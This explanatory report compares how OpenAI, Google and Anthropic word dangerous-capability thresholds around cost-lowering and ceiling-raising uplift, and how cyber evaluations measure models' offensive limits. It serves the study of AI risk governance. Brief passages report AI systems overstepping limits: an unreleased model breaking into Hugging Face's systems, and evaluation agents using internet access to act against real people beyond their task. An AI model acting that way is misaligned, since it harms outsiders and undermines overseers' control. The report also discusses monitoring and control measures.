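# Cost-lowering and ceiling-raising uplift in dangerous capability evaluations

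## What the two kinds of uplift are

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Many have also published rules on what they will do if a model has such an ability. AI can help an attacker in two ways. It can make possible an attack that was out of the attacker's reach (ceiling-raising uplift), or it can make a familiar attack cheaper, so that the same money pays for more of them (cost-lowering uplift). Should a company's safeguards start only when AI lets attackers carry out new kinds of attack, or also when it lets them carry out familiar ones more often?

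In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was rewriting the document that defines that level, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Evaluations, frameworks and thresholds

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would bring a severe harm closer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three common approaches in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The quickest compares a new model's test scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. In a bottleneck assessment, experts pick out a stage where would-be attackers tend to get stuck, and testers check whether the model gets people past it. In a threat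 simulation, novices might work through a long stretch of a mock attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates.

A high evaluation score does not by itself make a model dangerous. In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno explains why by describing a ladder that leads to a gate. The rungs are an actor's money, skill, equipment and access, and the gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor. A model adds rungs, and the same few may be enough for a well-equipped laboratory to reach the gate but leave a beginner far below it. The gate's height represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how severe it would be.

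A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The first appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 the evaluation group METR counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. Developers could instead base thresholds on the computing power used in training, an estimate of risk, or a described outcome. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), developers favor capability thresholds for cyber risk because capabilities track risk better than computing power does and are easier to measure than risk itself.

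That choice already favors ceiling-raising uplift, because a statement like "the model can do X" can describe a new attack but doesn't obviously cover the number of attacks per year. Frequency comes in mostly through automation. The forum treats a fully autonomous attacker as a critical step partly because such a system could work on many targets at once, without pause.

### Uplift depends on the baseline

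Uplift is the difference AI makes to what an attacker achieves. To measure it, an assessor needs a baseline, meaning the tools and help the attacker would have anyway. The most direct way to establish a baseline is to run an experiment with a control group. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, half the participants had AI tools for a series of hacking tasks and the other half did not.

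Developers measure uplift against different baselines. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google measures extra harm against a world without generative AI. According to METR, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for help to novices with biological and chemical threats. Amazon counts only what a model adds "beyond other publicly available research or tools". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises this wording for not defining how much added help is "material".

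The choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose a company finishes a model that can coach a novice through an attack, and a rival's free model can already do the same. The uplift is large against Google's or OpenAI's baseline but may be zero against Amazon's, since the novice could have used the rival's model. Google considers rival models later, when it decides whether a release is acceptable, because the marginal risk (the risk that one more model adds) is probably low if similar models are already public with few safeguards. But if the baseline is updated as rival models come out, ten releases in a row can each make an attack slightly easier without any of them counting as material, even though together they help attackers a lot.

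### Two groups with invented budgets

Take two criminal groups. All the numbers here are invented.

The first group has $100,000 a year and attacks small firms. Each attempt costs $10,000 and one in ten succeeds, so the group makes ten attempts and breaks into one firm. With AI, an attempt costs $2,000, so the group makes fifty attempts and breaks into five firms. The odds of success and the sort of victim stay the same. This is cost-lowering uplift, where AI lets an actor carry out an attack it could already manage, but with less money, time or skill.

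The second group makes ten attempts a year on large banks and has no method that works against their defences. With AI it still makes ten attempts, but one succeeds. This is ceiling-raising uplift, in which AI lets actors carry out attacks they could not carry out without it.

Raising the ceiling is not by definition worse than lowering the cost. The small-firm group has added four break-ins a year and the bank group has added one, so the bank group has added more harm only if one bank break-in does more damage than four at small firms.

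Some measures of uplift also fail to capture the change in one group or the other. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the probability that it succeeds without. For the small-firm group, this is 0.1 divided by 0.1, or 1, which means no uplift, even though its successful break-ins have risen fivefold. For the bank group, it is undefined because the probability of success without AI is zero. In practice that probability is seldom exactly zero. If it were one in a thousand, the bank group's efficacy uplift would be 100, a very large improvement in something it could, in theory, already do.

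### New to the actor, or new to the world

Calling a threat "new" also requires a baseline. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) separates threats that AI expands from threats that AI introduces. AI expands a threat when more people can carry out a known attack, when those who already could do so more often, or when targets that were not worth the effort become worthwhile. AI introduces a threat when the attack would be infeasible without it. For example, no human team could realistically control a swarm of drones in which each drone follows its own path.

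Some uplift lets a novice do what only experts could do before. The 2018 division classifies this as expansion, because the attack already existed and only the number of people capable of it has grown. It is a ceiling case if we judge by what is new to the actor, since the novice could not carry out the attack before. If we judge by what is new to the world, it is a cost case, because a known attack has become possible without the years of training or the expert's fee it used to require.

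Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, drew the same distinction in biology. He expected language models mainly to bring existing capabilities to more people, and biological design tools, which are AI systems that learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents, to raise the ceiling of what anyone could do. In his scheme, using both kinds of tool raises the ceiling and also lets more people reach it. Developers have since moved some way towards that combination. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they are building chat interfaces into design software so that people without expertise can operate it, but the effect on overall risk is unclear, particularly for novices compared with people who already have expertise.

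The distinction matters to defenders. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) lists novelty and a "broadened attacker base" as separate reasons an AI capability might do damage. An attack new to the world can get past existing defences because nobody designed them to stop it. When many novices use a known attack, the number of incidents rises, but a defence may already exist, though perhaps not at the scale needed.

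Developers have not settled the matter either. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* places existing pathways to severe harm under its High level and unprecedented ones under Critical. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to treat uplift that accumulates across many novices, compared with uplift that helps one actor carry out one very large attack. It also mixes the two kinds of uplift when it describes what most frameworks look for. By its description, a model crosses the line when it "meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources, or time" that low-skill actors need, which is how one would describe cost-lowering uplift, but most of these actors could not carry out the attack at all without the model.

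### How a lower cost becomes a longer reach

It is hard to avoid mixing the two kinds of uplift, because a large enough fall in cost lets people carry out an attack they could not afford before. Suppose an attack costs $1,000,000, and one group has $2,000,000 a year while another has $100,000.

| Cost of one attack | Attacks a year, richer group | Attacks a year, poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 2 | 0 |
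| $500,000 | 4 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 20 | 1 |

Only the price has changed, but the two groups get different kinds of uplift. The richer group gets cost-lowering uplift from each fall in price. The poorer group gets nothing from the first fall, but the second lets it make one attempt a year where it could make none before, which is ceiling-raising uplift. In general, a group with budget *B* and a cost per attempt of *c* can make *B*/*c* attempts, rounded down to a whole number. Uplift is ceiling-raising when that number goes from zero to one, and later increases only let the group make more attempts.

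Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), writing for Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, base their whole approach on this point, which they call the cost collapse argument. They observe that complex attacks have long been limited mostly to well-resourced groups because some stages require so much time and skill. For example, an expert can take months to find a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker does not know about. If a model does part of that work, labour costs fall, which lowers the barrier to attack. On their account, cost largely set the ceiling on what most attackers could do.

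Cheaper attacks also change who gets attacked. *Offense at Scale*, a 2026 essay by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, gives the example of a software firm with fifty employees. Expert intruders leave such a firm alone mainly because they have more valuable targets, not because of its defences. If the cost per target drops far enough, the firm becomes worth attacking. This is strictly cost-lowering uplift, because no attacker has learned anything new, but the firm would then face a kind of attacker it has never had to plan for. Irregular makes only this conditional claim and gives no figure for how far the cost per target has fallen.

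Cost-lowering and ceiling-raising uplift remain distinct in some cases. Musheno points out that a model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material. Cheaper advice does not help someone who lacks them. Some attacks, such as the drone swarm, were impossible with human labour at any price, while others were possible but too expensive. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes mass spear phishing, in which every victim gets a fraudulent message written specially for them, as infeasible at the time, but still counts it as the growth of an existing threat. Enough skilled con artists could have written the messages by hand if someone had been able to pay them.

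### Google DeepMind's three terms

Rodriguez and colleagues also name three categories of cyber risk. "Capability uplift" means AI improves attackers' skills, so more of them can launch sophisticated attacks. "Throughput uplift" means AI makes attacks faster and larger in scale. "Novel risks from autonomous systems" covers new threats from AI agents that act by themselves.

Throughput uplift corresponds closely to cost-lowering uplift. Capability uplift is ceiling-raising uplift judged by what is new to the actor, so DeepMind's researchers and the 2018 report put the same novice in opposite categories. The novel risks category comes closest to what is new to the world, but it also includes automated reconnaissance and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), both of which human attackers have done by hand for decades.

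| What AI changes | New to the actor? | New to the world? | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* | Rodriguez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group repeats a familiar attack more often | No | No | Expands an existing threat | Throughput uplift |
| A novice carries out an attack that experts already could | Yes | No | Expands an existing threat | Capability uplift |
| An autonomous system carries out an attack that nobody could before | Yes | Yes | Introduces a new threat | Novel risks from autonomous systems |

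DeepMind has no separate category for a team of experts who use AI as an ordinary tool and come up with an attack nobody has seen. Its closest term is "capability uplift", but DeepMind defines that by how many actors gain rather than by how far the best of them get.

A single model can also belong in several rows. In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly gave attackers speed and scale, which is throughput. OpenAI says Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, which would let people break into systems they could never have broken into before. It can also do this across many systems "without a person guiding each step", which removes much of the labour that used to limit how often anyone tried.

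## How published safety frameworks word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for cyberattacks, a lower one mostly about the volume of familiar attacks and a higher one mostly about unprecedented attacks. Google has a single threshold, which depends on how much extra harm the company expects. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattacks.

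Suppose a model's only effect was to make it ten times cheaper to carry out ordinary ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The model might reach OpenAI's lower level, depending on how strictly one reads the wording. It would reach Google's threshold only if Google considered the attacks high-impact and the added harm severe. It would cross none of the thresholds Anthropic lists.

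| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Cost |
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Help novices create known threats | Ceiling (new to the actor) |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets | Ceiling (new to the world) |
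| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological threat without human help | Ceiling, and the removal of human labour |
| Google, cyber | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Expected harm |
| Google, chemical to nuclear weapons | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Expected harm |
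| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Ceiling (new to the actor) |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | Stand in for the scarce specialists needed to develop them | Ceiling (new to the world) |

### Where OpenAI puts cheaper attacks

OpenAI's general definitions of its High and Critical thresholds seem to correspond to cost-lowering and ceiling-raising uplift. High covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical covers those that could create "a qualitatively new threat vector". The detailed definitions for each field fit this distinction less closely.

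OpenAI rates a model High for cyber capability if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Removing a bottleneck could let attackers carry out the same attack more often, so this is close to a cost-lowering threshold. OpenAI also says it worries that "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks" could upset the current balance between attackers and defenders.

But OpenAI gives no figure for how much cheaper or more frequent attacks must become, so much depends on how strictly one reads the verb "removes". If a model halves the time an expert needs to find a usable flaw, the expert can find twice as many in a year but still has to do the work. The model has eased the bottleneck without removing it, so on a strict reading it stays below High. OpenAI's two examples favour the strict reading, because both involve automation. In one, the model runs whole operations against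 "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-defended) targets. In the other, it automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. However, OpenAI introduces the examples with "including", so a model that lowers costs in another way might also qualify.

The example about whole operations also sets a minimum difficulty for targets. A model that could attack only badly defended firms would not meet it, even if it could attack thousands a day. So the test for OpenAI's High level depends partly on what the model can break into, although OpenAI's reason for the level is about cost and volume.

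In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it gives "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help to create known threats. This is ceiling-raising uplift in the sense that the ability is new to the actor, even though the threat is not new. Yet the risk OpenAI attaches to it is a greater "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks with known agents. The reasoning seems to be that there will be more attacks if more people are able to carry them out. But attacks could also increase if trained groups that can already make such weapons used AI to make them faster or for less money, and the High level doesn't cover this because it mentions only novices.

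Critical isn't purely about novelty either. In biology, a model can qualify by completing, without human intervention, the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a *regulated* biological threat, meaning one that governments already know about and control. The weapon would not be new, but nobody would have to do the skilled work. Similarly, in cyber, human teams already find zero-days in well-defended systems, but a model that did so across many critical systems without human guidance would be unprecedented. In both fields, OpenAI treats the complete removal of human labour as a change in kind. This fits the cost collapse argument from Google DeepMind's researchers, who hold that complex attacks were out of reach largely because skilled labour was expensive.

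The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, had something closer to a plain test of cost-lowering uplift. It had four levels, and a model reached Medium for cyber if it made attackers markedly more productive at key tasks. OpenAI gave a more than twofold time saving as an example. A Medium score did not block a release. Version 2 dropped Low and Medium and kept only High and Critical.

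### What the two levels trigger

Whether a capability is rated High or Critical affects when OpenAI must have safeguards in place. At High, it must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and security controls while it develops the model. For cyber capabilities, it must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using the model widely inside the company. At Critical, it must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

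When OpenAI wrote version 2, it had not decided what safeguards would be good enough at Critical, and the instruction for that level was to "halt further development" until it had specified them. OpenAI had to do so in the summer of 2026, when early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical. At about the same time, another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

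According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks, keeping its largest planned training run on hold, and isolating the environments in which models run code. It also extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. By its estimate, monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity monitored. In September, OpenAI said that its safeguards at this level must cover both people using the model for attacks and the model taking harmful actions nobody asked for. It judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, but planned to limit the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

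Neither of OpenAI's two conditions for a Critical rating refers to cost. A model that makes known attacks cheaper stays at High, however far the cost falls, unless it can also work without people or do something new. A High rating can delay a model's release, while a Critical rating can stop its training. OpenAI reported that Astra uses far fewer output tokens (the units of text a model produces) than its predecessor when it develops exploits, which is relevant to the cost of an attack.

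OpenAI's planned rewrite may change the wording, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios. But OpenAI's August announcement contained no new threshold wording, and in September the company still classified Astra under the two Critical conditions from version 2.

### Severe harm and the "net new" test

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition doesn't require the harm to come from one event, so in principle many small attacks could add up to it. If a typical attack did $1 million of damage (an invented figure), it would take 200,000 extra attacks to reach $200 billion.

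Before OpenAI sets thresholds for a field, it asks whether the field meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework. There must be a plausible route from AI to harm, the relevant abilities must be measurable, and the harm must be severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable".

An outcome is net new if nobody could bring it about with existing tools and without frontier AI, "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the comparison. This idea of novelty is much wider than the one behind the Critical level, because a familiar attack can count as new. In the earlier invented example, criminals with $100,000 a year used to break into one small firm and now break into five. Five break-ins for that money were impossible before, so the outcome is net new, even though the group has learned nothing. Read literally, the definition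 would cover almost any fall in cost, so the framework has to rely mainly on its requirement of severe harm to exclude small cases.

By contrast, the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion fits a single large attack better than many small ones. It requires that people feel the severe harm immediately, or that there be no feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred. A single attack that shuts down a country's power supply would fit. A steady rise in ordinary break-ins fits less well, because each one does too little harm to count as severe, even if the victim feels it at once. The total becomes severe only after months or years, and in that time companies can improve their defences and police can make arrests.

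OpenAI uses these criteria to decide which fields to track, not whether a particular model has reached High. Cyber already qualifies as a tracked field. So although OpenAI counts lower cost as a form of novelty, the net new test can't show that a model which halves the cost of an attack has crossed a threshold.

### Google's move from cost to expected harm

Version 2.0 of Google's framework, from February 2025, set an explicit cost threshold for cyber. A model reached it if it could significantly assist with high-impact attacks and so reduce their overall cost by an order of magnitude or more, for example from $1 million to $100,000.

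Google's framework no longer includes that figure. In version 3.1, from April 2026, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Google's list of changes for version 3.1 doesn't include a new definition of the cyber threshold, which suggests that the definition changed in version 3.0, in September 2025.

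Expected harm is the size of a harm weighted by how likely it is. For a group of attackers, a simple version is

*H* = *N* × *p* × *D*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that each succeeds and *D* is the damage from one success. Say a break-in at a small firm does $200,000 of damage and one at a bank does $20 million. (These figures are invented too.) The small-firm group goes from ten attempts to fifty with a one-in-ten chance each time, so its expected harm rises from $200,000 to $1 million. The bank group still makes ten attempts, but its chance of success rises from zero to one in ten, so its expected harm rises from nothing to $20 million. AI raised *N* in one case and *p* in the other, but the results are in the same unit and one can simply compare them.

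This makes expected harm the most even-handed of the three companies' approaches, since nobody has to decide which kind of uplift a model provides. The current wording counts only the resulting harm, which corrects a flaw in the version 2.0 threshold. A tenfold fall in cost would have crossed that threshold even if attackers then carried out no more attacks than before, while a fivefold fall would not have crossed it even if the number of attacks rose sharply.

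A threshold based on expected harm is harder to check than one based on the cost of an attack. One can measure, at least roughly, what an attack costs with and without a model. To estimate expected harm, one also needs to know how many attackers would use the model, how often they would try and how much damage they would do. Google gives no figure for "severe" and no formula for combining these quantities. It relies on expert assessment and "early warning evaluations" that test specific threats, and it acknowledges that its judgements will often be partly subjective. The text therefore gives outsiders little basis for disputing Google's judgement about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

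The phrase "high impact" also narrows the threshold before anyone estimates the harm. The small-firm group's attacks would probably not count as high-impact, however many there were. Google could have covered such attacks with the lower "tracked capability levels" it introduced in version 3.1, which are for models that could lead to significant but not severe harm. It has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but none yet for cyber, though it says it may add more. If the concern is frequency, cyber seems to need such a level more, because a large number of moderately harmful incidents is much easier to imagine in cybercrime than in nuclear terrorism.

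Google also limits its weapons threshold to help for actors with low to medium resources. Its cyber threshold has no such limit, so help to state hackers counts as much as help to amateurs.

Before releasing a model that reaches the cyber threshold, Google needs a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google also recommends protecting the model against theft by insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It considers stronger protection unnecessary because defenders can automate their work too and society can adapt if someone steals the model. It is less optimistic about defences against chemical and biological weapons.

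### Anthropic's thresholds leave out cyber

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, which took effect in July 2026, lists four thresholds. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for AI systems that could sabotage the institutions that rely on them, and one is for the automation of research. None corresponds to OpenAI's High level for cyber or to Google's cyber threshold.

One reason may be how Anthropic defines the subject of its safety policy, "catastrophic risk". It uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A rise in ordinary cybercrime, even a costly one, would probably not qualify, but a sufficiently severe cyberattack might, so the definition doesn't fully explain the gap. Anthropic says it handles other harms through its usage policy and research, and covers legal requirements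 beyond the safety policy in separate documents.

Both weapons thresholds concern ceiling-raising uplift. A model meets the threshold for known weapons if it significantly helps people with something like an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It meets Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it can replace "the scarce human expertise" now needed to develop them. The test case is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Without AI, or with only the best models of 2023, this team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the model must remove that need. The resulting weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

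This is a ceiling threshold in practice because such specialists are scarce. If there are only a few hundred suitable people and hardly any would agree to help, most teams cannot buy the expertise at any price. A team that could hire one would save only a salary, and for that team the threshold would be closer to a cost threshold. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May and said the change was meant to track the threat more closely.

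Anthropic also gives its thresholds a different role from OpenAI's. Until February 2026, it was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may be less safe. For known weapons, it plans to keep or improve its existing protections.

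Anthropic's recommendations for the industry use capability to determine when a developer must act, and the likelihood of harm to determine whether it has done enough. Once a model has crossed the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic wants its developer to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm".

### Only the AI research thresholds have cost figures

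None of the current cyber or weapons thresholds includes a figure for cost or speed. But all three companies mention cost or speed when they describe a model that could automate AI research, and two of them give numbers.

OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it produced a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and kept this up for several months. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace its entire research staff at "competitive costs", which it defines as within a factor of five. Google's highest research threshold is a model that can fully automate the work of any of its teams that improve AI, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". So the companies accept that a capability in AI research may matter only below a certain price, since a system that could replace a researcher at a thousand times the salary would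 change little.

Cost also matters to attackers. A model that can break into a bank for $50 million in computing costs is not much use to a gang that hopes to steal $5 million. The model would still count as Critical under OpenAI's wording, which covers what a model can do but not what it costs to run.

The companies probably give figures for their own research but not for attacks because they have data on their research. A developer knows what it pays its researchers and how fast its models have improved. In its framework, Google says it may judge the research thresholds partly by its own rate of progress, since it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. For misuse, it warns that other people may try much harder to draw out a model's abilities than the company did when it tested them. Criminals also don't publish what they spend, so a figure such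 as "ten times cheaper" requires an estimate of what the attack originally cost.

### What the law counts

Since 2025, developers have also had to consider legal definitions. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act. When it released the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

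California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk mainly by harm. OpenAI states the threshold as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The single-incident condition matters a great deal for cost-lowering uplift, because a thousand separate attacks that each did $10 million of damage would cost $10 billion in total, but none would come near the threshold. A cyberattack counts under the definition only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a criminal who directs an AI tool to attack more victims would fall outside that clause.

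The European approach is broader. OpenAI's definition of cyber offence, which closely follows the European code, covers both kinds of uplift, but only for sophisticated, large-scale attacks. AI may significantly lower "the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or it may significantly increase the impact that attackers can achieve, for instance through automated discovery of flaws or "attack scaling". The definition gives no numbers.

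To apply these rules, OpenAI sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers. Tier 1 includes models that give "material technical assistance" to active operations that use known methods, so much cost-lowering uplift would count only towards the lowest tier. Tier 2 repeats the High wording about bottlenecks but adds that the uplift must go to "small organizations". OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 combine a greater volume of existing attacks with "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting flaws, so Tier 2 looks less like a pure cost threshold than High does. Tier 3 repeats the Critical wording almost exactly.

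OpenAI therefore uses nearly the same descriptions of capability in two documents that define severe harm differently. Severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars in one and at $1 billion in the other. If OpenAI had derived its capability thresholds from the amount of harm, the lower figure should have led to lower thresholds.

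## Tests of the hardest attack a model can carry out

Most of these thresholds describe something a model can do, such as attacking a well-defended network without human help. To find out how close a model is, evaluators usually give it hacking tools, plenty of computing time and a set of tasks that normally require an expert, then record the hardest one it solves. If that task resembles what the threshold describes, the model may have crossed it. If the model gets stuck on much easier tasks, its developer can argue that it is not yet close to the threshold.

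These tests are designed to detect ceiling-raising uplift. They account for cost only as a limit on how long each test runs, but that limit affects the result a great deal.

### From puzzles to whole networks

The basic task is the capture-the-flag challenge, a contained security puzzle that the model solves by finding a hidden string. These puzzles are easy to grade, and evaluators can make them as hard as they like. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, sorts its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives this breakdown for 70 tasks that it uses to compare new models with older ones.

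| Level | Experience a person would need | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The expert level matters most for finding a ceiling, and it has the fewest tasks. No model could complete any expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

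A puzzle tests one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many steps in the right order. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to combine them or recover from their own mistakes. Evaluators therefore also use cyber ranges, simulated networks where the model has to complete a whole attack.

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

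This was fast progress. Eight months earlier, in August 2025, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reported that all current models scored 0% on OpenAI's own ranges unless they received hints. The two companies' models faced different ranges, so the results aren't directly comparable, but at that time there was little reason to expect a model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish.

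A model that breaks into a network may still fail to complete the attack. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes software that builds cyber ranges automatically by linking existing security exercises. Its developers built 1,148 ranges and had leading models attack them. Between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that got past the first weak point failed to complete the rest of the attack.

Evaluators also try models on real systems. AISI had several models look for weaknesses in its own cloud platform, and one found a five-step route for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. The tokens for that discovery cost less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. This kind of success is more convincing than a solved puzzle because nobody put the weakness there for the model to find. Failure on a real system is harder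 to interpret because the system may not have had a weakness to find.

A fair test of the ceiling also gives the model whatever a real attacker would have, including internet access. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had used that access to act against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It was ready to resume most testing at the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Real attackers don't face these controls, so the safer tests may somewhat underestimate what a model could do for them.

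### Measuring the length of a task

A list of solved puzzles doesn't show how quickly models are improving, so AISI also rates each puzzle by how long an expert would need to solve it. It timed experts on more than a third of the puzzles and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes, with 2.5 million tokens per task.

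In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

This estimate is fairly robust, although estimates of this kind depend on a small number of models and tasks. Leaving out any one model from before Mythos Preview still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In June 2025, Peters estimated a similar doubling time, about five months, using five other sets of tasks (*extending cyber task horizons*, 2025). The best models then had an even chance of completing tasks that took people six minutes.

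The scale is less reliable for long tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six. Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily complete others that people find hard.

### Why a budget cap lowers the ceiling

Evaluators limit the number of tokens or turns (single actions by the model) in each test, partly to save money and partly to compare models fairly. These limits used to make little difference, because older models soon got stuck and extra tokens only added to the cost.

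AISI and Irregular report in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that models released around November 2025, unlike earlier ones, could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. Each ran some of its private cyber tasks, allowing up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as ones the models couldn't solve.

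In AISI's results, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As a formula,

*S* = *a* + *b* × log₂ *T*

where *S* is the success rate, *T* is the number of tokens per attempt, and *a* and *b* depend on the model and the tasks. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The pattern can't continue forever, since no success rate exceeds 100%, and some tasks may be impossible for a model at any budget.

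A budget cap makes the measured ceiling too low, but removing the cap doesn't reveal the true ceiling. If success keeps rising with the budget, the evaluator still has to stop spending at some point, and the result is the hardest attack the model can carry out for that much money. A government with a large budget might get further with the same model, and a small gang might not get as far.

The same token limit allows different spending for different models. By AISI's estimates, a range run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One Opus run cost as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs. However, the DeepSeek model got less far per run, and more runs don't help if it always gets stuck at the same step.

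A report on a model's ceiling should state the test's budget. AISI recommends that evaluators publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and spending, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the model was weak or the test ended too soon. Some organisations already do this, but not all.

### When models solve everything

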